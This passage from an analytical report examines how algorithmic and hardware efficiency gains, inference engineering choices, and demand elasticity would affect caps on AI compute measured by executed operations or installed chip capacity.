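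Two other results support this. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models, not just those on the frontier, the price on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improvements alone would explain. They also compare their result with experiments by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who held hardware constant and measured a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025, or only about 1.8-fold a year.

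*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* attributes even more of the cost reduction to algorithms, with about 104 percent assigned to a productivity residual and minus 1 percent to graphics chips. This split is hard to accept when the chips' performance per dollar has risen so much. Because the study uses posted prices, its residual would also include the effect of shrinking profits. The study dates a shift from technology-driven to competition-driven price cuts to May 2024, when DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14 per million input tokens. That is hard to reconcile with a residual that leaves no share for competition.

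Profit margins shrank for some products. DeepSeek launched its reasoning model R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI charged $15 for o1. R1 may have been cheaper to run, so the gap does not show how much of the $15 was profit, although *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* treats it as proof that o1's price reflected market power and not cost. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls 13-fold a year. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that they found this cost falls by about 66 percent a quarter when a capability is new and by 32 percent after two years, which also suggests shrinking margins. One explanation Emberson and Roodman offer is that sellers can charge a scarcity premium for a new capability until rivals catch up.

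But competition can remove a given margin only once. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI serves its GPT models at a gross margin of about 50 percent. If competition eliminated that margin, the price would halve. Under a binding cap, even this saving would go to permit holders, as would the saving from cheaper hardware.

### Cheaper chips and narrower numbers

Since 2023, the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49 percent a year, according to Epoch AI, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Growth was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then rose to roughly 100 percent a year as spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. These figures use each chip's specified peak performance, which real workloads do not reach.

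None of this lets a provider do more under an executed-operations cap. A chip that uses less electricity per operation doesn't help either, unless the cap counts electricity. An installed-capacity cap has the same effect if it counts peak FLOP/s, because a chip that is twice as fast uses twice as much of the allowance.

Number formats are more complicated. A computer stores each number as a string of bits. A 16-bit format can distinguish 65,536 values, an 8-bit format 256 and a 4-bit format only 16. Narrower formats round more coarsely, which can make a model's answers worse. But narrower numbers take up less memory, move faster and need simpler circuits to multiply, and a chip can usually perform about twice as many operations per second each time the width halves. Developers already use narrow formats widely. The parameters of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, take 4 bits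 each, so a trillion of them fit into 500 gigabytes instead of the 2,000 they would fill at 16 bits.

A narrower number format doesn't change the number of operations, so a cap on executed operations that counts them all equally would give providers no extra tokens for using one. It would slightly favor wider formats, because a provider short of permits but not of chips would want the most accurate answer from each operation. Most providers would probably keep 4-bit formats where the loss of quality is small, since they still save on chips and electricity.

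The incentive reverses if the rule weights operations by bit width. Epoch AI's price-performance series does this by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the width of the format, so a 4-bit operation counts a quarter as much as a 16-bit one. This is sensible for comparing chips, but in a cap it would let a provider that moved from 16 to 4 bits process four times as many tokens on the same allowance.

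An installed-capacity cap creates a similar incentive if it counts a chip the same whatever number format it runs in. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent by its speed at 16 bits. Nvidia's GB200 rack, with 72 chips, reaches 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 4 bits. If halving the number of bits doubles the speed, the rack's 16-bit rate is 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which counts as about 180 H100-equivalents. A provider that ran it at 4 bits would get up to four times as many operations as its 16-bit rating implies. Rating chips at their fastest format would close this gap, but would penalise anyone who needs 16-bit accuracy. Because FLOP means floating-point operations, a rule that used the term literally would also miss integer operations, which can do much of the same work.

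### What happens when a model answers a request

The remaining causes of cheaper tokens concern how busy the chips are. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models this for Kimi K2.6 running on a GB200 rack, with requests of 8,000 input tokens and replies of 1,000 tokens. The rack can do arithmetic and move data from memory at the same time, so the analysis assumes each stage lasts as long as the slower of the two.

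In prefill, the model processes the whole request at once. For each input token it computes keys and values, which are numbers it will use to relate later tokens to this one, and stores them in memory as the KV cache. The rack has to move the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory to the arithmetic units once per batch, which takes 0.9 milliseconds regardless of how many requests are in the batch. The arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond per request, or about 100 milliseconds for a batch of 100, so arithmetic limits how fast prefill runs.

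In decode, the model writes the reply one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every new token, the rack must move all 500 gigabytes again, along with each request's KV cache of about 265 megabytes. For 100 requests with 1,000 tokens each, moving the data takes about 920 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes at most 50. The limit on decode speed is therefore memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data from its memory, and the arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

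Providers have found several ways to use the waiting time. One is a larger batch. Moving the parameters takes equally long for 800 requests as for 100, so each additional request spreads that time more thinly. Another is chunked prefill, in which the arithmetic units start reading the next batch's requests while the current batch is still in decode. With chunked prefill, Epoch AI's formulas give these times for a batch of B requests, in milliseconds:

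arithmetic, prefill and decode together = 1.5 × B

moving data, prefill and decode together = 869 + 0.5 × B

At 100 requests, the rack needs about 919 milliseconds, produces about 109,000 output tokens per second and uses its arithmetic units 16 percent of the time. At about 870 requests, the two times are equal and the same rack produces 667,000 tokens per second, six times as many, with no change in the number of operations per token. Beyond that point, a larger batch makes each user wait longer without increasing output. Without chunked prefill, the batch of 870 would take about 2.2 seconds instead of 1.3.

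Real racks perform worse than these formulas predict. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's architecture. It found that chips reached 65 percent of their peak arithmetic rate and 30 percent of their peak bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The 30 percent also reflects the time chips spend exchanging data with each other, which Epoch AI's model leaves out. These figures come from one family of models on Nvidia chips, and commercial providers may do better or worse.

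Longer requests make arithmetic the limit at smaller batch sizes, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the text's length while the KV cache grows only in proportion to it. With 25,000 input tokens, this happens at a batch of about 130 instead of 870. Longer requests also sharply reduce output per chip. After calibration, Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000-token requests, 6 billion with 25,000-token requests and 500 million with 128,000-token requests.

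These totals count only output tokens. At 8,000 input tokens per 1,000 output tokens, producing 20 billion output tokens per second means processing 180 billion tokens per second in total. These chips make up about 40 percent of the world's stock, or roughly 8 million H100-equivalents, and at their 16-bit peak they could process only about 125 billion tokens per second with this model. Epoch AI's estimate is higher, despite imperfect utilisation, because it assumes 4-bit arithmetic for the parameters. A regulator who set an installed-capacity cap from 16-bit ratings would have underestimated what the chips can do.

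### How the counting rule changes the engineering

The same improvement can stretch one kind of cap and leave another unchanged. The table shows how each cause of cheaper tokens affects a cap on executed operations that counts all number formats equally and a cap on installed capacity measured in peak FLOP/s.

| Cause of cheaper tokens | Tokens per executed operation | Tokens per unit of installed capacity |
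|---|---|---|
| Cheaper or less power-hungry chips | No change | No change |
| Thinner profit margins | No change | No change |
| Narrower number formats | No change | More, if the cap rates chips at 16 bits |
| Larger batches, chunked prefill | No change | More |
| Faster memory | No change | More, while memory limits decode |
| Speculative decoding | Fewer | More, while memory limits decode |
| Latent attention | Fewer | More, while memory limits decode |
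| Reusing stored results for repeated input | More | More |
| Fewer active parameters at equal quality | More | More |

Speculative decoding, which most large providers probably use, is the clearest example of the conflict. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. Each proposed token that matches the main model's own prediction is accepted and saves a pass, so the rack moves the parameters less often. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding speed at a given batch size and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. But the main model also performs operations on the tokens it rejects.

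If the main model checks four tokens for every three it keeps, speculative decoding increases the number of tokens it processes by only about 4 percent for a request with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, because most of the work is prefill. For a reasoning model that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 8,000, the increase is 30 percent. A provider under an installed-capacity cap would readily accept that increase. Under an executed-operations cap, it would turn speculative decoding off or reserve it for customers who pay for speed.

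Attention involves a similar choice. Kimi K2.6 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed version of the keys and values, so the KV cache is much smaller and decode moves less data. But decode also requires more arithmetic, because the model works directly on compressed vectors that are longer than the ones ordinary attention would use for each calculation. Epoch AI estimates that this takes three to four times as many attention operations per token as ordinary attention in a model of the same shape. By its figures, attention takes up more than half of the arithmetic time in decode even with requests of 8,000 tokens. An executed-operations cap would therefore give developers reason to go back to designs that use more memory and less arithmetic, although the larger caches would require more chips for the same number of users.

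If a cap on executed operations makes operations scarce while chips remain plentiful, a provider gains nothing from filling its batches. It could run small batches, leaving its arithmetic units idle most of the time, and sell faster replies. The world would then use more chips for a given number of tokens, and chip counts would be a poor check on whether providers obey the cap.

An installed-capacity cap would push providers to use every chip fully and, because the rule counts arithmetic and not memory, to buy chips with as much memory bandwidth per FLOP/s as possible. Bandwidth per FLOP/s is already rising by about 20 percent a year, based on Epoch AI's finding that the bandwidth of installed chips grows 4.1-fold a year and their arithmetic capacity 3.4-fold. A cap would probably speed up that rise.

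US export controls offer a precedent because they limited chips' arithmetic performance. Nvidia designed the H20 for China under those rules, with weak arithmetic but fast memory. According to Epoch AI's figures, the H20 offered about a third as much peak performance per dollar as the H100 in early 2025. Customers still spent $4.4 billion on H20s in the first quarter of that year. They had few legal alternatives, so the sales do not prove that they preferred the chip, but they evidently found it useful despite its weak arithmetic.

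Leaner models are the cause that stretches both caps. The main technique so far is the mixture of experts. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, so it performs about an eighteenth of the operations it would if all were active. This somewhat overstates the technique's advantage, because a model that used all its parameters would probably give better answers. Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models offered the best value among open models at medium and high prices, while ordinary models still offered the best value at the lowest level of accuracy. The mixture-of-experts models in their sample were often newer, so some of that advantage may come from other improvements.

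Mixture-of-experts designs stretch an executed-operations cap further than an installed-capacity cap. In a large batch, different tokens are routed to different experts, so the rack has to move nearly all the parameters at each decode step. Kimi K2.6 performs as many operations on its parameters per token as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, but moves about thirty times as much data. Under an executed-operations cap, that extra data movement requires no permits, so developers would have reason to build very large models that use only a tiny fraction of their parameters for each token.

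Caching also saves operations, because the model skips most of prefill for text whose KV cache the provider has kept. A cached token costs around a tenth as much as a fresh one. The saving can be very large for programming agents, which repeatedly send the model much the same files. Caching uses memory, which neither cap limits.

The 3.2-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms would therefore stretch the two caps by different amounts. Nobody has measured how much of that gain comes from fuller batches and narrower formats, but if they contributed a factor of 1.5, a cap on executed operations would support about 2.1 times as many tasks after a year. A cap on installed capacity, rated at 16 bits, would support about 3.2 times as many. At that rate, the difference would compound to more than sevenfold over five years.

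Gains from fuller batches and narrower number formats could not compound for that long, because both have limits. A provider that already reaches 65 percent of peak arithmetic can gain at most another factor of 1.5 by keeping its chips busier. Going from 4-bit to 2-bit numbers would at best double the speed again, if models still worked well with four possible values for each parameter. An installed-capacity cap would therefore loosen faster in its early years, especially for providers that start with half-empty batches and 16-bit models. After that, how fast either cap loosened would depend mainly on how quickly developers reduced the operations a task requires.

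## Operations needed for a finished task

The number of operations a task requires is the FLOP a model performs per token multiplied by the number of tokens it processes to finish the task. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with fewer FLOP per token, but the newest systems process far more tokens per task because they reason at length, read long documents and work through many steps. Under a fixed cap on executed operations, AI systems can finish more tasks only if the number of operations per task falls.

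### Fewer operations per token

Distillation shrinks a model while keeping much of its ability. A developer trains a large model, has it write out step-by-step solutions, and trains a small model to imitate them. The small model, which has far fewer parameters, then answers users. Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), cautions that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Test scores may therefore overstate how many real tasks a small model can take over.

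Mixture-of-experts designs also reduce FLOP per token, but Gundlach and colleagues suspect that each expert must exceed some critical size to be useful, which would limit how finely developers can divide a model.

Sparse attention saves operations on long texts by comparing each new token with a selection of the earlier ones instead of all of them. Selecting 2,000 of 128,000 earlier tokens reduces the comparisons for a new token to one sixty-fourth, although making the selection also takes some arithmetic and may leave out relevant tokens. The method saves little on short requests, where calculations with the model's parameters account for most of the operations.

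A provider can also route easy requests to a small model. If it sends 80 percent of requests to a model with a tenth of the active parameters, and all requests are equally long, average FLOP per token falls to 28 percent of its previous level. If the small model fails on one in ten of its requests and the large model has to redo them, FLOP per finished request is 36 percent of its previous level. The saving therefore depends heavily on how well the provider can tell easy requests from hard ones.

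A smaller model can also use more operations per task than a larger one. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on a test of reasoning over long documents. Models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens to match the scores of models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. If a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute, the weaker models used about a third as many operations per token, and therefore about three times as many operations for the same result.

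### More tokens per task

Each token of a model's reasoning takes about as many operations as a token of its answer. Developers trained the first reasoning models by reinforcement learning. In an example from Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), this training let a model make good use of reasoning about 30 times longer than before, and the extra length improved its scores much more than the training did at a fixed length.

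Agents multiply the number of tokens further. An agent is a model that works in a loop. It takes a step, such as running a program, reads the result and chooses the next step. Everything it has read and written goes into a record that it needs at every later step.

The table compares these ways of working for a model with 32 billion active parameters, not counting the operations for attention. The question and the direct answer take 500 tokens each, and the agent adds 2,000 tokens to its record at each of 50 steps. The numbers are illustrative.

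| Task | Tokens processed | FLOP | Multiple of a direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer to a short question | 1,000 | 6.4 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Same question, reply 30 times longer | 15,500 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 15.5 |
| Agent, with caching | 100,000 | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ | 100 |
| Agent, without caching | 2.55 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 2,550 |

Without caching, the agent processes its whole record again at every step, so total processing grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. With caching, it processes each token only once. This cuts the total by a factor of about 25 here, and would cut it by a factor of about 50 if the agent took 100 steps. But a provider that already caches everything it can cannot reduce the total further this way, and its agent still needs 100 times as many operations as a direct answer.

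Agentic tasks also depend more on memory and on the links between chips than simple requests do. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A cap on installed capacity that counted only FLOP/s would not restrict that extra growth.

Real use has moved towards longer tasks. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to hundreds of models. They describe a shift from single-pass answers to reasoning and multi-step work with tools. They had token counts and timings but no text, so they could not measure how many tokens a successful task took.

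*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) estimates that, for the most capable models, the number of parameters grew about 4,000-fold over seven years and the number of tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. If every parameter were active, operations per task would have risen 400 million-fold, or about 17-fold a year. That is an overestimate, because many recent models activate only a small part of their parameters. The tasks also became longer, which would require more tokens even if efficiency had stayed the same. In 2019, models could do software tasks that take a person a few seconds, and by late 2025 they could do tasks that take a few hours, succeeding about half the time.

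### How fast training has become more efficient

Research on algorithmic progress mostly measures how many fewer operations a developer needs to train a model to the same level a year later.

Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the operations needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. The standard estimate for language models comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. According to MIRI's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025), that paper found that the compute needed for pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, fell about threefold a year. Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

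*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also by Ho and colleagues, gives a higher central estimate of about 6-fold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. They put many benchmarks on one scale of capability and assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the gain in capability from a given increase in compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama family, then used it to work out b for other models. The result is very sensitive to k, because converting a rise in b into an equivalent amount of compute means dividing by k inside an exponent. If k were half as large, a 6-fold gain would become a 36-fold gain.

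Ho and colleagues also compared models directly, looking for later models that matched an earlier one with less training compute. The reductions ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. They had few data points and called the method "quite unreliable".

MIRI uses much the same direct method and trusts it more. Its analysis combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score in a series, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The median line gives a 16-fold yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given score between 2023 and 2025. A subjectively weighted mean gives 57-fold, rounded up to 60 in the title. The individual lines range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold.

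A commenter on the post argued that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result because their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A rerun without them still gave 16-fold for the median and 44-fold for the weighted mean, and the commenter withdrew that objection. The commenter's other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data, so a later model may match an earlier one's score without matching its ability. The post's overall estimate is about 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

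All these direct comparisons measure catch-up progress, or how fast developers learn to reproduce existing abilities. Reproducing an ability is easier than reaching a new one, partly because the first model to have the ability can write training data for later models. Catch-up is the more relevant rate for a serving cap, since most users want known abilities at lower cost. But it describes the compute needed to train a model, which the developer uses once, while a serving cap limits the operations used to run the model afterward.

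### From training gains to serving gains

Training a model takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens in operations, and running it takes about 2 × parameters per token. Gundlach and colleagues use the rule of thumb that parameter count grows with the square root of training compute, which holds if developers increase model size and training data in proportion. A model trained with a third of the operations then has 1/√3 of the parameters, so a 3-fold gain in training efficiency cuts the operations needed to run the model only about 1.7-fold per token.

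| Estimate | Yearly gain in training | Implied yearly gain per token served |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (image models) | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 2.4-fold (1 to 7) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparisons | 10-fold (2 to 400) | 3.2-fold (1.4 to 20) |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 4-fold |
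| MIRI, weighted mean | 57-fold | 7.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues' estimate from inference prices, about 3-fold a year, is in the middle of the right-hand column. This is mildly reassuring, although their figure also includes changes in tokens per task. Their estimate makes the highest training estimates look less plausible as a guide to serving. MIRI's post also uses inference prices as slight evidence for a lower rate.

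The square-root rule implicitly assumes that progress reduces model size and training data by the same factor. A method that reached the same ability with a third of the parameters and the same data would cut operations per token 3-fold. One that needed a third of the data for a model of the same size would reduce training compute just as much, but would not reduce the operations per token needed to serve the model.

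Developers also deliberately depart from the rule. A company that expects to serve a model billions of times can save money overall by training a smaller one on far more data than the rule suggests. A serving cap would strengthen that incentive, because the extra training would not count against it. The rule is also a poor guide to mixture-of-experts models, whose active parameters can shrink while the total grows. Distillation can produce a student model that takes very little compute to serve, but estimates of the student's training compute usually leave out the operations used to train its teacher.

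Reasoning causes a more serious failure. If a developer teaches a small model to reason for longer, it can match an earlier model with much less training compute. This counts as algorithmic progress in the direct comparisons, even though the new model may write many times more tokens for each task.

MIRI's post gives an example from Alibaba's Qwen family. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, outperformed it with a tenth of the training compute. The newer model cost more to use because it wrote many more tokens at about the same price per token. However, it activates only about 3 billion parameters per token, while the older one activates all 72 billion, so it performs about 24 times fewer operations on its parameters per token. Unless it processed more than 24 times as many tokens per task, a cap on executed operations would have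 allowed more tasks with the newer model, even though users paid more for each one.

### Cheaper for old tasks, dearer for new ones

The most direct measure of progress in serving is the price of a finished task at a fixed quality. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, defines such a measure as the lowest spending at which a model reaches a target score. If a model can't reach the score at any price, the measure has no finite value. So an ability that no model had last year has no earlier price, and its high starting price does not appear as an increase.

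This reconciles the two trends that Gundlach and colleagues found: the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. They note that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

Larger models account for part of the rise. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. By the square-root rule, model size would grow about 2.2-fold a year. Models also work longer, which accounts for much of the rest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that about half the progress on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, coincided with higher spending on inference. Spending mattered much less on a mathematics benchmark and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, possibly because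 reinforcement learning raised those scores without making each run more expensive.

Whether a provider's average operations per request rises or falls depends on the mix of old and new tasks. Suppose that after a year every existing task takes a third of the operations it used to, but one request in ten is now a new kind of task that takes ten times as many as an old task once did. The average request then takes 0.9 ÷ 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.3 times as many operations as before. The provider's records would show falling efficiency, and a regulator who judged the cap by this average would miss the threefold improvement for users who kept to their old tasks.

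Market-wide price data cannot yet show whether the price per task is rising or falling. Zhu multiplied each model's posted price by the output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests, then adjusted for capability. One version of the index rose 36 percent a year, another rose 120 percent and the third fell 38 percent. All twelve intervals Zhu calculated include zero. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu had to use the same counts for earlier months, so the index does not reflect changes in how many tokens a given model uses.

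Zhu's result is consistent with the 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of fixed performance that Emberson and Roodman report. Emberson and Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets, and Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models on the resulting frontier. Costs may have fallen steeply for users who always switch to the cheapest adequate model, but not at all for those who stay with a familiar provider. A binding compute cap would give both groups more reason to switch.

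### Whether the cost of new abilities persists

Toby Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how long new abilities keep requiring a lot of compute. Ord starts from the chart in OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Ord calculates that, at the latter rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

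Early gains from reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training because developers had started with so little of it. Ord estimates, as an illustration, that a tenfold increase between o1 and o3 might have raised that total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once developers spend as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, a further tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached equal spending on the two in July 2025. Ord concludes that having models work for longer is the main remaining way to turn compute into ability. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it has to pay for this longer work every time someone uses the model.

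In its reply of February 2026, Epoch AI accepts much of this, including that harder tasks often need more steps, but argues that the cost of a given ability falls so fast that the burden may not last. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to solve roughly 27 percent. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's price per token was higher, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold at a yearly rate. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability generally falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At the upper end, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

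Epoch AI also doubts the estimate of 10,000. The published charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. A later study also found that a better training method had more than twice the slope of an older one, though at much smaller scale. In another essay, Ord discusses the common argument that reasoning models beat the models they came from even with reasoning turned off, citing Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI as an example. If they are right, part of the gain from reinforcement learning requires no extra tokens when people use the model.

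Some of Ord's evidence supports Epoch AI's point about falling costs. He reports that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score on two benchmarks, and he takes this to show that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning brings little improvement. But a provider under a compute cap can use GPT-5 to finish the same work with a third of the tokens, which saves compute as long as GPT-5 performs less than three times as many operations per token.

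Much of the cost that disappears with newer models seems to come from pushing a model to the limit of its ability. Ord used METR's data to estimate what different models cost on software tasks for each hour the work would take a person. For GPT-5, his figures imply about $10 for a task that takes a person 45 minutes and about $240 for one that takes two hours. The longer task takes a person 2.7 times as long but costs about 25 times as much to run on the model. A later model that can do two-hour tasks comfortably would avoid most of that extra cost, though it would still need tokens in rough proportion to the length of the work. Ord warns that METR's prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were estimates and could be several times too high, but if they are off by the same factor at both task lengths, the ratio doesn't change.

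On this reading, Epoch AI is right about any particular ability and Ord is right about the newest ones. But under a cap, the fall would be slower than Epoch AI's example suggests, because its 5- to 10-fold yearly rate includes cheaper chips and thinner margins, neither of which saves operations. At the threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms, a task would still need about a tenth of its original operations after two years, whereas the cost in the $50,000 example falls to a hundredth.

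### How far the gains could go

Nobody has a good estimate of the fewest operations a task could take. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, attempts one for training. It puts a human lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ FLOP and assumes 10²⁹ for GPT-6, which did not yet exist. If operations were equally useful in both, AI training would need to become 100,000 times more efficient to match people. Forethought expects that better data and better algorithms than the brain's could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. The midpoint of the combined range is a trillionfold improvement.

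The square-root rule is unlikely to hold for improvements this large. If it did, matching human learning efficiency would cut operations per token about 300-fold, and a trillionfold improvement would cut them a millionfold. A 300-fold gain would take about ten years at 1.7-fold a year, or about five years at 3.2-fold. The physical limits therefore give little reason to expect efficiency gains to end before 2030.

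Practical limits may arrive sooner. Epoch AI expects that a model below some number of parameters is too small to be a capable general agent, however well its developer distils it. Tokens per task also have a minimum, because the model still has to output the answer. If a reply contains 15,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, cutting the reasoning can reduce the total by at most a factor of 31. When an agent writes a long program, the program makes up more of the total, so the possible reduction is smaller.

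An agreement that restricted research on algorithms, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would, could stop the gains well before any of these limits. In the earlier example, with demand doubling each year and an elasticity of 1.2, a threefold yearly reduction in operations per task lowers the price per task under the cap to 18 percent of its starting level after five years. If research proceeds at half that speed, operations per task fall about 1.7-fold a year and the price rises 1.8-fold over the same period. If providers gain only one threefold improvement, by adopting methods that others already use, the price rises about 7-fold. In this example, restricting research affects the price more than a tenfold difference in the size of the cap would.

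The draft includes the restriction because the same progress undermines limits on training. A model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would fit under the draft's 10²⁴ limit after about two years at a threefold yearly gain, or after about ten months at MIRI's median of 16-fold. Small models trained within that limit can already do a lot. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so the draft would have allowed it under supervision.

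Negotiators could try to exempt research that lowers the cost of serving models but not of training them. Caching and routing are the best candidates, although routing works only if good small models exist. Most other methods lower both costs. Distillation lets small developers get capable models with little training compute, which a training limit is meant to prevent. Sparse attention reduces the compute needed for long texts in both training and use. Even methods that only speed up inference would weaken a training limit that counted chips or time, because reinforcement learning depends on large amounts of inference.

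## How demand responds to cheaper and to scarcer AI

More efficient models raise the total computation users would buy if the price elasticity of demand, ε, is above 1, and lower it if ε is below 1. Economists began to estimate ε from AI market data in late 2025. Most of their estimates are close to 1, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The estimates also mainly reflect how users switch between competing sellers, rather than how the whole market responds to price.

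### Coal, rebound and backfire

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons warned that more efficient steam engines would not reduce England's coal use. Blockworks' *What crypto investors can learn from Jevons paradox* quotes him as calling it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to think that using fuel economically reduces consumption. James Watt's engine needed less coal for each task, but coal consumption rose sharply.

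Coal use would have grown somewhat even with the old engines, because Britain's population, factories and railways were all expanding. We therefore can't work out from the total rise how much extra coal people burned because engines had improved. Almost every claim about the Jevons paradox in AI has the same problem.

Economists have since estimated how much extra energy people use when efficiency improves. Suppose a new method halves the energy a service needs. With an elasticity of 0.35, in the middle of the long-run range that Dimitropoulos and Sorrell give for energy, total energy use falls by 36 percent instead of 50. The extra use, called rebound, offsets about a quarter of the expected saving. With an elasticity of 1.5, total energy use rises by 41 percent, an outcome called backfire.

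Estimates for energy therefore suggest a moderate rebound, and may overstate it because people respond more to rising energy prices than to falling ones. But much of this evidence concerns established uses such as heating and driving. People are still finding new uses for AI, as they were for the steam engine in Jevons's time.

### When one seller cuts its price

For *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues collected daily token counts and prices from the public pages of OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. To estimate the price elasticity of demand, they used only open-weight models, because several companies host the same open model at different prices. Hosts of a closed model nearly always charge what its developer charges.

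They ran three regressions on 32,539 observations, each covering one host, one model and one day. When they controlled only for the date and a few features such as speed, the elasticity was 0.55. That figure is too low because better models cost more and attract more use, which hides part of the effect of price. Controlling for the model as well gave 1.08. Their preferred regression, which compares hosts of the same model on the same day and allows for each host's lasting advantages, gave 1.11. Its standard error was 0.22, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5.

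Demirer and colleagues read this as evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run. When a host cuts its price, some of the customers it gains switch from other hosts of the same model or from other models, which doesn't add to total use. The elasticity of the whole market must therefore be smaller than the elasticity for one host, which at 1.11 is only slightly above 1. They also warn that OpenRouter's software often chooses the host for the user, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from the software rather than from users.

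The logic is sound, but 1.11 seems too low for sellers of an identical product. With that elasticity, a host that wanted the highest immediate profit would charge about ten times its cost. Some open models have more than 20 hosts, and competition among them should make such a markup impossible to keep. More likely, many developers take longer than a day to change hosts, so daily data miss much of the switching. If the true elasticity for one host is 3 or 5, the market's elasticity could be smaller than that and still be above 1.

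The design also can't detect how the whole market responds to price. If every host of a model cut its price by 20 percent on the same day and use doubled, the regression would attribute the doubling to an effect specific to that model on that day rather than to the price cut.

The abstract of the 2026 journal version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, subtitled *How Firms Buy and Sell AI*, mentions neither elasticities nor the Jevons paradox. A passage from the paper, quoted in asator's German newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, describes firms that use falling prices to buy better AI and not just cheaper AI. In the data behind this, from the 2025 version, the average price paid per token stayed roughly level during 2025, while the median benchmark-index score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44.

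Better models often need more operations per token, so a firm that spends its savings on a larger model may process the same number of tokens and still use more computation. An elasticity measured in tokens would not capture that increase, which matters because the cap limits computation.

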